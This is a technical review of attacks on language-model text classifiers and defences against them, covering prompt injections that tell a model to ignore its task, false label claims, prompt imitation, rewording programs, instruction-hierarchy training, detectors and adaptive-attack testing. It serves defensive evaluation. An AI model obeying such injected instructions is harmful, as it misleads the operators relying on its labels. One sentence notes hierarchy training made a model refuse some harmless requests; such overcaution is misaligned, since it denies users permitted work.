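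Attacks on classifiers are easier to measure than attacks on chat behaviour, but not necessarily easier to stop. Rando and colleagues say that defending against even small changes to images remains a largely unsolved problem after a decade of research. They also discuss an argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier has to give each label in the right context. For example, a toxicity filter that never labelled a comment "harmless" would catch every toxic comment but also block all the others. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is hard to define what it would mean for a chatbot never to reveal it, or to test that it never will.

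An attack success rate of 2% can also mean different things for classifiers and chatbots. If 2% more spam reaches an inbox, the recipient deletes a few more messages, so average recall is a reasonable measure of the damage. A single harmful reply from a chatbot can be serious, and other people may be able to reuse the prompt that produced it. Rando and colleagues accept that newer chat models may resist typical attacks better, but they see little improvement in the worst case.

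### Readers and feedback

A jailbreak prompt only has to work on the model, so it can be long, strange or unreadable. A spammer's message has to get past the classifier and still interest its recipient, which rules out many alterations. Those that remain may look like ordinary writing and so be harder for a moderator to notice.

Someone attacking a chatbot can usually read its reply and adjust the next prompt. Two of the three jailbreak programs that Liu and colleagues tested do this automatically, using one LLM to revise the prompt and another to judge the replies. A classifier with two labels gives the attacker at most one bit per text, and a spam filter may give none. However, the rewriting program Dynamic Deceptor often succeeded with labels alone, so operators can't rely on limited feedback to protect them.

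Classifiers that reveal confidence scores are easier to attack, because programs such as TextFooler can use the scores to guide their search. No comparable score measures how close a chatbot is to giving a harmful reply. According to Rando and colleagues, this is one reason human experts still find better attacks on chatbots than automated searches do.

### Why refusal training does not protect a classifier

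Let *F* be the set of replies that a chat model should refuse to give. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply belongs to *F*. The permitted labels *Y* of a film-review classifier have nothing in common with that set:

$$Y = \{\text{positive},\ \text{negative}\}, \qquad Y \cap F = \varnothing$$

If the model labels a complaint "positive", the label is wrong, but neither the request nor the kind of answer is something it should refuse. Training a model to decline harmful requests therefore doesn't, by itself, teach it which label is correct.

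Refusals can weaken a moderation system. A toxicity classifier has to process abusive comments, and if the model refuses to label one, a website that publishes unlabelled comments will publish it.

Liu and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks and accuracy in classification don't necessarily improve together. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which resisted jailbreaks well but performed badly on altered classification tasks, also struggled with unaltered texts. Given an instruction but no examples, it classified 18.9% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the versions before and after it. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so many of its answers were probably not valid labels, and the researchers did find that it often ignored the required answer format.

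They suggest that safety measures added to that version may have harmed its performance on other tasks. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not explained how those measures affect classification, and one bad version is weak evidence of a general trade-off. GPT-4o gives better evidence that resisting jailbreaks and classifying altered text are separate abilities. Its November 2024 version generally resisted jailbreaks better than earlier ones but was no more robust overall on altered classification tasks. None of these tasks involved spam or toxicity, where practice at recognising harmful requests might help more.

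Sultana and colleagues propose a different use of safety training, which is to teach models not to write messages that resemble spam. This would affect the model that rewrites the message, not the classifier that labels it. A spammer could switch to a model without such training or do the rewriting by hand. Attackers' rewriting requests are also hard to tell from honest ones. For instance, someone who regretted an angry draft might also ask for a respectful version of an offensive tweet.

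### An injection test on two models

Some attacks on classifiers do use instructions. Sultana and colleagues compared their rewriting programs with CombinedAttack, an existing prompt injection that adds a fake answer to the original task and tells the model to ignore that task. The table shows the share of correct labels that flipped.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 0% | 38.14% |
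| Second spam set | 0.69% | 67.34% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 2.15% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 44.00% |
| False political claims | 5.81% | 100% |

The GPT-4o figures correspond to about nine successes in roughly 670 texts. On the same five sets, Dynamic Deceptor's natural-sounding rewrites flipped 47% to 97% of GPT-4o's labels and 61% to 100% of Llama's. The comparison isn't exact. The rewriting program could try again after a failure, and some rewrites changed the correct label, whereas an injection can leave the original message intact. But GPT-4o's resistance to injected commands did not protect it from rewording, unless nearly all the rewrites of its texts changed the correct label.

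An attacker can reuse the same injection pattern for every message, while each rewrite takes several calls to a model. However, Sultana and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to know the developer's question to inject a suitable answer. A rewrite doesn't require this knowledge. People can also spot the injected text easily, as can the simple detectors covered in the next section.

### Ranking instructions by their source

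The training that Sultana and colleagues credit for GPT-4o's resistance teaches an instruction hierarchy, a rule about which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, another OpenAI paper, give OpenAI's current order: the system message first, then the application developer's message, the user's message and, last, output from tools such as a web search. Each source can limit the acceptable replies to a set *C*. Starting with all possible replies, $B_0$, the model should go down the ranking and apply each limit in turn:

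$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some replies satisfy both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a lower-ranked instruction leaves no acceptable reply, the model should ignore it.

Suppose a developer tells a model to classify a film review as "positive" or "negative", and the review criticises the film but orders the model to answer "positive". The developer's instruction allows only the correct label, "negative", so the two instructions conflict and the model should ignore the one in the review. But if the model takes the developer's instruction to mean only that it must answer with one of the two words, "positive" satisfies both instructions. A model that follows both instructions whenever it can will then give the answer the attacker wants.

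Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem in tasks they call closed-domain, such as summarising or translating a text, where the model should never obey instructions inside the text. The same is true of classification. They had an LLM write injections for these tasks, then collected answers from a model with an extra system message telling it to treat instructions in the text as data. After discarding the cases where the injection still worked, they trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message. In one example, the task is to list the main verbs in a text containing an instruction to print a greeting. The correct answer is a list of verbs that includes the one in the instruction.

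The developer also has to keep the instruction separate from the submitted text. Wallace and colleagues note that many developers put both in one message. They recommend putting the instruction in the system message and the submitted text in a user message.

This training addresses commands, but a reworded review contains no command for the model to ignore. False claims about the label, which an earlier section showed to work against other models, fall between commands and reworded reviews because they are statements rather than orders. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats both prompt injections and jailbreaks as failures of the hierarchy when they lead a model to act against a higher-ranked instruction. A reworded review doesn't fit this description well, because the model still follows the instruction to choose a label but chooses the wrong one.

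### Does the hierarchy explain GPT-4o's resistance?

OpenAI's paper supports only part of Sultana and colleagues' explanation, which refers to a difference in architecture and training. In that paper, Wallace and colleagues changed only the training and left changes to the architecture for future work. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, not GPT-4o.

The evidence for that model is good. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of it in similar ways, but gave only one the hierarchy examples. That copy was more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also resisted jailbreaks better, although the added examples contained none, but it was more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

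It is less certain that GPT-4o had this training when Sultana and colleagues tested it. OpenAI said in July 2024 that the smaller GPT-4o mini was the first model in its API to use the method (as quoted in Willison, 2024). Liu and colleagues list a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which presumably lacked it, and two later versions, which may have had it.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check. It has nine tasks, including classification, in which the system message sets the task and the user's message asks for something else. The table below shows how accurately models classified under this conflict. Without it, they all scored at least 99.6%.

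| Model | Classification | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 99.5% | 47.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 78.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% | 44.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.2% | 14.0% |

GPT-4o and Llama differ here as they do in Sultana and colleagues' test. But GPT-4o mini got fewer than half of the classifications right, even though OpenAI says it had the hierarchy training, so the training does not guarantee resistance. Qwen-2-72B did almost as well as GPT-4o, but it may have had similar training, because developers rarely disclose how they train models to handle different kinds of message, as Zhang, Li and colleagues note. The hierarchy training remains a plausible explanation for GPT-4o's low injection rates, but these comparisons can't confirm it.

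Resistance also depends on the type of conflict. In *Control Illusion* (2025), GPT-4o followed the higher-ranked of two conflicting constraints on its reply only 40.8% of the time on average, slightly less than GPT-4o mini (45.8%). Zhang, Li and colleagues measured a similarly low rate, 49.5%, for GPT-4o on single-turn conflicts between formatting rules. The model may be better at recognising an instruction as part of a text it has to classify than at choosing between two plausible requests about its style. An operator should therefore test injections on the classification task itself rather than rely on a general hierarchy score.

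More recent training has improved those general scores. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that revised its messages after each attempt. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attack in eight still worked. They left jailbreaks out of the training data because computer code can't grade them objectively, the difficulty Rando and colleagues describe.

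Some of the training tasks resemble classification. In one, the model has to find the latest city name in a message and answer with a city from a fixed list. OpenAI's summary of the dataset gives a simpler example, in which the model may answer only "yes" or "no". Code that checks only this rule would accept a wrong "yes", so a high score on such a task shows that the model kept to the format under attack, but not that its label was correct.

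### Borderline cases

An attacker can use prompt injection against a classifier by hiding an instruction in a negative review to label it "positive". The correct label is still "negative" because the instruction doesn't change the review's complaints. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a model had followed the injected instruction, but a classifier test also needs to compare the model's label with the correct one. The model might ignore the instruction and still misread the review, or it might comment on the instruction and give no label.

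A safety filter in front of a chatbot is itself a classifier and inherits the weaknesses of classifiers, even if the attacker wants a jailbreak. The operator can measure the filter's recall and false positive rate on texts with agreed labels, but measuring the harm done by the whole system also requires judging the chatbot's replies. A single success rate for the whole system doesn't show whether the filter or the chatbot failed. Rando and colleagues warn that adding layers of protection can make a system harder for outsiders to evaluate, even when the layers protect users.

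A model that grades essays from 1 to 5 also chooses from a fixed list, but attacks on it are harder to score than attacks on a spam filter because two examiners may disagree about the right grade. Rewriting an essay in a clearer style may also improve it, in which case a higher grade is correct. If a student rewrites a confused essay and the grade rises from 2 to 4, a tester can't call this a successful attack until examiners have graded both versions without knowing which came first.

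Another way to attack a grader is to add a phrase that raises its score for any text. Sultana and colleagues describe an earlier attack that searched a model's entire vocabulary for such phrases. They object that the search takes a lot of computation and that the phrases are often incoherent. Incoherent phrases are useful for testing, though, because adding one can't plausibly improve an essay. If the average grade over repeated runs goes up, the model has made an error, even if examiners would disagree about what grade the original deserved.

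## Defences and what they cost

A developer can defend a classifier by screening texts before the model reads them, changing the prompt, retraining the model, or letting the model reason for longer. Each has a drawback, such as more false alarms, lower accuracy on ordinary texts, or a slower and more expensive service.

How well a defence works depends partly on whether the attacker can respond to it. In a static test, researchers create the attacks before switching on the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker can probe the defended system and revise the attack until it gets through, as spammers did with early filters. Static tests are easier to run, but they can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

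### Screening texts before classification

The simplest screen rejects texts with high perplexity. If a text has *n* tokens, and a language model gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The screen suits attacks that leave garbled text.

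Sultana and colleagues tried this screen on the successful rewrites from their Deceptor programs. They set the threshold to flag at most 1% of unaltered texts. The screen missed between 94.4% and 100% of the rewrites that GPT-4o had misclassified, because text written by one language model tends to score as natural under another. A stricter threshold would mostly add false alarms, since the rewrites score about the same as ordinary texts.

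Another defence measured perplexity in windows of five tokens, so that one odd phrase in a long text would stand out. This caught 93% of the injected instructions in one set of spam and 62% in the other, with Llama-3-70B as the target. It missed every injection in the hateful tweets, toxic comments and political claims, and at least 97.8% of the rewrites in every test.

Another option is to ask a language model whether someone has tampered with the text. This produced no misses or false alarms on injected instructions, but it almost always failed on rewrites. For hateful tweets that Dynamic Deceptor had rewritten with GPT-4o, the detector missed 98.9% of the altered tweets and flagged 20.9% of the unaltered ones. These percentages match one flagged rewrite and 19 flagged originals among 91 pairs of tweets.

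At that rate, the detector would flag about 2,090 of 10,000 ordinary posts. If the website also received 100 rewritten hateful posts, the detector would flag about one of them, and moderators would have to read some 2,000 harmless posts to find it.

The estimate is rough because the unaltered texts were probably not ordinary posts. There appear to be as many of them as there were successful attacks, which suggests that they were the original hateful tweets. Harmless posts might cause fewer alarms. For the same attack, the false positive rate also ranged from 5.9% on one set of spam to 26.0% on toxic comments, so an operator would have to measure it on the website's own posts.

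The detector's instructions also affect how often it raises false alarms. Sultana and colleagues first used an existing prompt that told the model to judge whether a text was safe to pass to a superintelligent chatbot. With this prompt, the detector wrongly reported tampering in 91.9% of unaltered spam text messages and 86.4% of unaltered toxic comments, but in none of the unaltered film reviews. They think the model was reacting to harmful content in general. Testing the prompt only on film reviews would have missed these false alarms.

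### Paraphrasing the text first

A language model can also paraphrase each text before the classifier labels it. This may remove an injected instruction or change wording that the attacker chose carefully. Sultana and colleagues measured how many successful attacks on GPT-4o paraphrasing undid. The remaining success rate is the original rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that survived paraphrasing.

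| Texts | Dynamic Deceptor, before | After paraphrasing | Static Deceptor, before | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 40.4% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Second spam set | 47.4% | 35.4% | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 88.8% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 69.1% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 58.9% | 63.1% | 61.9% |

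Paraphrasing undid between 1.4% and 40% of the attacks, though the highest figure represents ten of only 25 successful rewrites. It did best on spam and worst on abuse, where Sultana and colleagues found that the paraphrasing model often removed the hostility. If the model also makes an unaltered insult polite, the classifier may let through a comment it would otherwise have caught. Developers should therefore compare recall on unaltered toxic comments with and without paraphrasing before using this defence.

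Sultana and colleagues paraphrased the rewrites only after the attack programs had finished them. An attacker could instead run Dynamic Deceptor against the paraphraser and classifier together, and keep only rewrites that still fool the classifier after paraphrasing. The table therefore shows how the defence performs against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it.

### Altered demonstrations, warnings and random markers

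He and colleagues tested three changes to the prompt of their Llama 3.1 8B classifier. The first replaces some of the ordinary examples in the prompt with attacked texts and their correct labels. For film reviews, the prompt might include a complaint followed by a false claim that the review is positive, with the correct label "negative". The model can then learn from the examples to disregard such claims, without retraining.

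When 10% to 15% of the demonstrations were altered, accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. The table shows how much each attack reduced recall with and without the defence.

| Texts to detect | False claims | Imitation of the prompt | Surrounding harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 62.2 → 4.6 points | 88.4 → 88.4 | 83.2 → 26.2 |
| Illegal advertisements | 95.5 → 51.7 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 47.9 → 0.6 |
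| Negative film reviews | 95.3 → 5.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → −2.6 |

The negative number means the classifier found slightly more of the negative reviews when harmless text surrounded them than when they stood alone. The defence had no effect on attacks that imitate the prompt. He and colleagues explain that these attacks exploit uncertainty about where the submitted text begins and ends, which more examples don't resolve.

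The altered demonstrations came from different texts than those in the test but were built with the same attacks, so they included the kind of claim the classifier would face. The results don't show whether the classifier would resist a claim with different wording, which an attacker could easily try after learning about the defence.

The second change is a written warning that the text may contain false claims, extra questions and answers, or hidden harmful statements. Its effect depended heavily on its length and position. The best version reduced the damage from surrounding harmless text by 39.4 points on toxic comments, but no version helped on film reviews or against imitation of the prompt. Warnings usually lowered accuracy by less than one point on film reviews and toxic comments, but a long warning in two places lowered it by 14.5 points on advertisements.

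The third change replaces the readable headings in the prompt with random strings, so that an attacker can't copy them. He and colleagues write in their introduction that this is highly effective against imitation of the prompt, but it had no effect by itself in any of the 18 combinations of settings and tasks they tested. This fits their earlier finding that an imitation works even with different headings. Llama seems to follow the general pattern of texts and labels, which random strings leave in place. Adding random tags around the submitted text didn't help either, and lowered accuracy on advertisements by 13.6 to 20 points.

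### Combining the prompt defences

The random markers did help in combination with the other two changes. He and colleagues report how many points of lost recall each combination restored. Adding this to the recall under attack gives the recall of the defended classifier:

$$R_{\text{defended}} = R_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} + \text{reduction in ASR}$$

These are the results for all three changes together:

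| Classifier | Accuracy lost on unaltered texts | Recall, false claims | Recall, imitation of the prompt | Recall, harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, strongest version | 11.6 points | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| Toxic comments, cheaper version | 4.2 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Illegal advertisements, strongest version | 11.0 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Illegal advertisements, cheaper version | 7.1 | 30% | 32% | 100% |
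| Negative film reviews | 2.5 | 100% | 53% | 100% |

In tests by He and colleagues, the combined defences that worked against all three attacks lowered accuracy by about 11 points on toxic comments and advertisements. The version that lowered accuracy less on toxic comments still missed every comment that imitated the prompt, and the film-review version missed almost half of the reviews that did. These results don't support their conclusion that a combined defence can stop all three attacks while lowering accuracy by less than 5 points.

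The perfect recall scores may also overstate how well the defence works. In these tests, only texts from the target class carried added material, and the same was presumably true of the demonstrations. The model may have learned that any text with many passages or a claim about its own label is toxic. If so, it would catch every attack but also flag a harmless comment that quotes several others. Testing for this requires adding the same material to harmless texts and measuring the false positive rate.

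Even without such additions, the strongest version could cause many false alarms. Suppose recall on unaltered toxic comments stays at 88.4%, so all the new errors fall on harmless comments. A drop in accuracy from 90.4% to 78.8% on a balanced test set then means the false positive rate rises from 7.6% to 30.8%. Among 10,000 comments of which 100 are toxic, the filter would wrongly flag about 2,300 more harmless comments.

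He et al. tested the defences only on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran only the attacks on DeepSeek V3.1, so it's unknown whether the combination would protect a larger model. The defence also relies on demonstrations, but DeepSeek was most accurate without them.

### Disguising the labels

Label Disguise Defense renames the labels a classifier can choose from. For example, the classifier's demonstrations might label film reviews "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative". If a review contains an injected instruction to classify it as "negative", that word is no longer one of the possible answers. After the model answers, a program translates "good" back into "positive".

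Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, tested this on 200 film reviews, each followed by an instruction to choose the wrong sentiment. They used nine model configurations and eight pairs of substitute labels, taught through two to eight demonstrations. Four pairs, such as "happy" and "sad", had some association with good and bad, while the other four, such as "cat" and "dog", had no obvious one. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the same attack on a classifier with ordinary labels and demonstrations.

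| Model | Accuracy under attack, ordinary labels | "good/bad" | "happy/sad" | "cat/dog" | Punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.4% | +1.8 | +11.7 | −14.4 | −47.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | +3.2 | −1.4 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | −0.8 | −11.7 | −29.0 | −39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 64.3% | +9.6 | +2.1 | −11.4 | −42.8 |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | −1.9 | −3.5 | −16.4 | −8.0 |

On average, related words worked better than unrelated ones in all nine configurations, but better than the ordinary labels in only three. At least one of the eight pairs beat the ordinary labels in seven configurations. Li and Shan identified these pairs after seeing the results, so a developer would need separate test data to choose one.

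In the abstract of a February 2026 version of the paper, Li and Shan were more optimistic, writing that the defence restored some of the lost accuracy for every model. The revised text shows how much this depends on the comparison. Under attack, GPT-4o mini was 82.5% accurate without demonstrations and 83.1% accurate with demonstrations that used the related labels, which looks like a small gain. But it was 89.0% accurate with demonstrations that used the ordinary labels, so the disguise removed most of the benefit of the demonstrations.

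Even where accuracy rose, the cause is uncertain. If *C* is accuracy on reviews without the attack and *L* is the accuracy lost to the attack, the gain from new labels has two parts:

$$\text{gain} = (C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}) + (L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}})$$

The new labels may make the attack less effective or make the task easier. Li and Shan have no results for unattacked reviews with the same demonstrations, so they can't separate these two effects.

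They also didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence. The injected instruction always used the words "positive" and "negative", even when the classifier used other labels. An attacker who guessed or discovered the substitute labels could name those instead. It is also not obvious how the defence would help against polite rewording.

### Retraining the classifier

A developer with access to a model's weights can train it on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues developed SP-Defense to counter the one-word attacks on BERT described earlier. It retrains a classifier on sentences that differ from ordinary ones by a single influential word. This lowered the success rate of their own attack program by an average of 30.4% for BERT and 21.2% for DistilBERT across four datasets. Accuracy on unaltered texts mostly fell by less than 1%.

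Chandler reports a larger difference in some tests, where attacks succeeded 66% of the time with competing methods and 33.7% with SP-Defense. In other applications the difference was only about 2%. Even in the better result, a one-word attack still works on a third of texts. Retraining made this kind of attack harder on small fine-tuned classifiers and reduced accuracy only slightly, so it is worth trying there.

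A developer who uses an LLM through an online service may not be able to retrain it, but may be able to train a small detector that checks texts before they reach the LLM. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents such a detector for AI agents, which are programs that use an LLM to carry out tasks with tools such as email. A web page that an agent processes may contain an instruction that its user never gave. The detector labels each sentence as malicious or harmless and removes the ones it labels malicious. Because the detector is also a text classifier, an attacker can try to fool it by rewording the instruction.

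It judges a sentence partly by its context. Let *φ* turn a text into an embedding, *q* be the user's request, *s* the document, and $s_{-j}$ the document without sentence *j*. The detector combines the embedding of the sentence itself with the difference that the sentence makes to the whole:

$$x_j = \big[\,\phi(s_j),\ \ \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\,\big]$$

A sentence-by-sentence check that ignores context would treat "Book two tickets" the same wherever it appeared. The sentence might be harmless in a friend's email about a film the user wants to see, but suspicious in a review that the agent is only meant to summarise.

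To harden the detector, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik mixed altered examples into its training. If *α* is the share of altered examples, training reduces

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{altered}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}$$

where *L* is the detector's error on each kind of example. They created the altered examples in two ways. One nudges the numbers in a malicious sentence's embedding in the direction that most increases the error, even if no real sentence has that embedding. The other has an LLM paraphrase the malicious instructions, without checking which paraphrases fool the detector.

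### What happens when the attacker adapts

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik tested their detector and ten other defences, first against fixed attacks and then against a program that revised its injected text by trying it on the defended agent. The table shows selected results for an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The detector in the last row was trained without altered examples.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive |
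|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| DataFilter, an LLM that deletes instructions | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| ProtectAI, a detector | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| Progent, limits on the agent's actions | 62.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Context-aware detector | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

In the fixed test, PIGuard and the context-aware detector both stopped every attack. Once the attacker could adapt, more than a quarter of attacks got past PIGuard. A developer who saw only the fixed test would have had no reason to prefer either defence, apart from the number of tasks the agent could still complete.

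Without a defence, the adaptive program succeeded less often than the fixed attack. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the risk.

Adding altered examples to the training data lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks further. On these tasks it could fall to zero, with a modest drop in the number of tasks completed. Paraphrases generally preserved slightly more usefulness than altered embeddings. It's encouraging that training on simple paraphrases helped, because they were much weaker than the adaptive attacks and much easier to produce. On banking and workplace messaging tasks, the agent became much safer with little or no loss of usefulness, but on GitHub tasks it lost a lot of usefulness for a small gain in safety.

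These tests measured resistance to hidden instructions, so they don't show how well a spam or toxicity classifier would resist rewording after similar training. Any developer of a fine-tuned classifier could test this by training it on LLM paraphrases of spam or toxic comments and then attacking it with a different program. People would have to check the labels of the paraphrases before training, because paraphrasing can remove the abuse from a comment and the model might then learn to flag polite ones.

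### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can often control how much they write. Having a model reason more is a defence that requires no knowledge of the attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against a variety of attacks. More reasoning generally made the attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate approached zero, but there were important exceptions.

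Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning can also make smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, but only if the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. When the steps were visible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A classifier can avoid the most obvious exposure by returning only its label. A website that shows users the model's full reasoning to explain why it blocked a post would lose that protection. Wu, Xiang and colleagues also warn that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning.

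More reasoning may not help if the model starts from a faulty reading of its input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports an experiment with altered images, in which one model described each image and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified it from the description. When the describing model was easy to fool, giving Claude more time to reason didn't make the classifications more robust. Text classifiers don't usually work in two steps like this, but those with a paraphrasing defence do. If the paraphrase has removed an insult, the classifier can't recover it by reasoning for longer.

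For a single text classifier, the likely benefit of reasoning before answering depends on the attack. If a scathing review ends with a claim that it is positive, a model that lists the complaints first has a good chance of detecting the contradiction. A politely reworded review contains no such contradiction, so the model has to recognise the criticism itself. Reasoning might help there too, but developers should test the two attacks separately. Reasoning also takes time and money for every text, so a busy website might use it only for uncertain cases, although it would then miss wrong labels given with high confidence.

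### Measures to test and report

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a website receives *N* texts, a share *π* of them toxic, and attackers alter a share *a* of the toxic ones. If the defence raises recall on altered texts from $R$ to $R'$ and the false positive rate from $F$ to $F'$, while recall on unaltered toxic texts stays the same, then

$$\text{extra catches} = N\pi a\,(R' - R), \qquad \text{extra false alarms} = N(1 - \pi)(F' - F)$$

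The strongest combined defence for toxic comments raised recall from zero to 93.6% when the comments imitated the prompt. At the false-alarm increase estimated above, a website with 10,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, would wrongly flag about 2,300 more comments. If attackers altered all 100 toxic comments, the defence would catch about 94 more of them, or one for every 25 extra false alarms. If they altered only ten, it would catch about nine more, or one for every 245. An operator who can send suspicious comments to a slower check might accept this many false alarms, but one who blocks comments automatically probably shouldn't.

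To make this calculation for a real system, a deployer needs the following measurements, with and without the defence:

- recall and the false positive rate on unaltered texts from the website itself, including quotations, heated but acceptable arguments and other texts that resemble attacks;
- recall on texts altered in each way that an outsider could manage, reported separately, because an average can hide an attack that always works;
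- the false positive rate on harmless texts with the same kinds of alteration, to find out whether the classifier has learned to recognise the alteration instead of the harmful content;
- recall against new wordings and additions that the developer didn't use to build the defence;
- recall against an attacker who can submit texts to the complete system, including any screen or paraphraser;
- the delay and cost per text, and the number of texts that the defence sends to human reviewers.

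The adaptive test matters most, and it can be simple. A tester can give a rewriting program the defended classifier's labels, allow it as many attempts as the website would allow a user, and have people label the texts that get through. If the website limits each account to five submissions an hour, the tester should also try several accounts. The report should give the highest success rate among all the attacks, fixed and adaptive.
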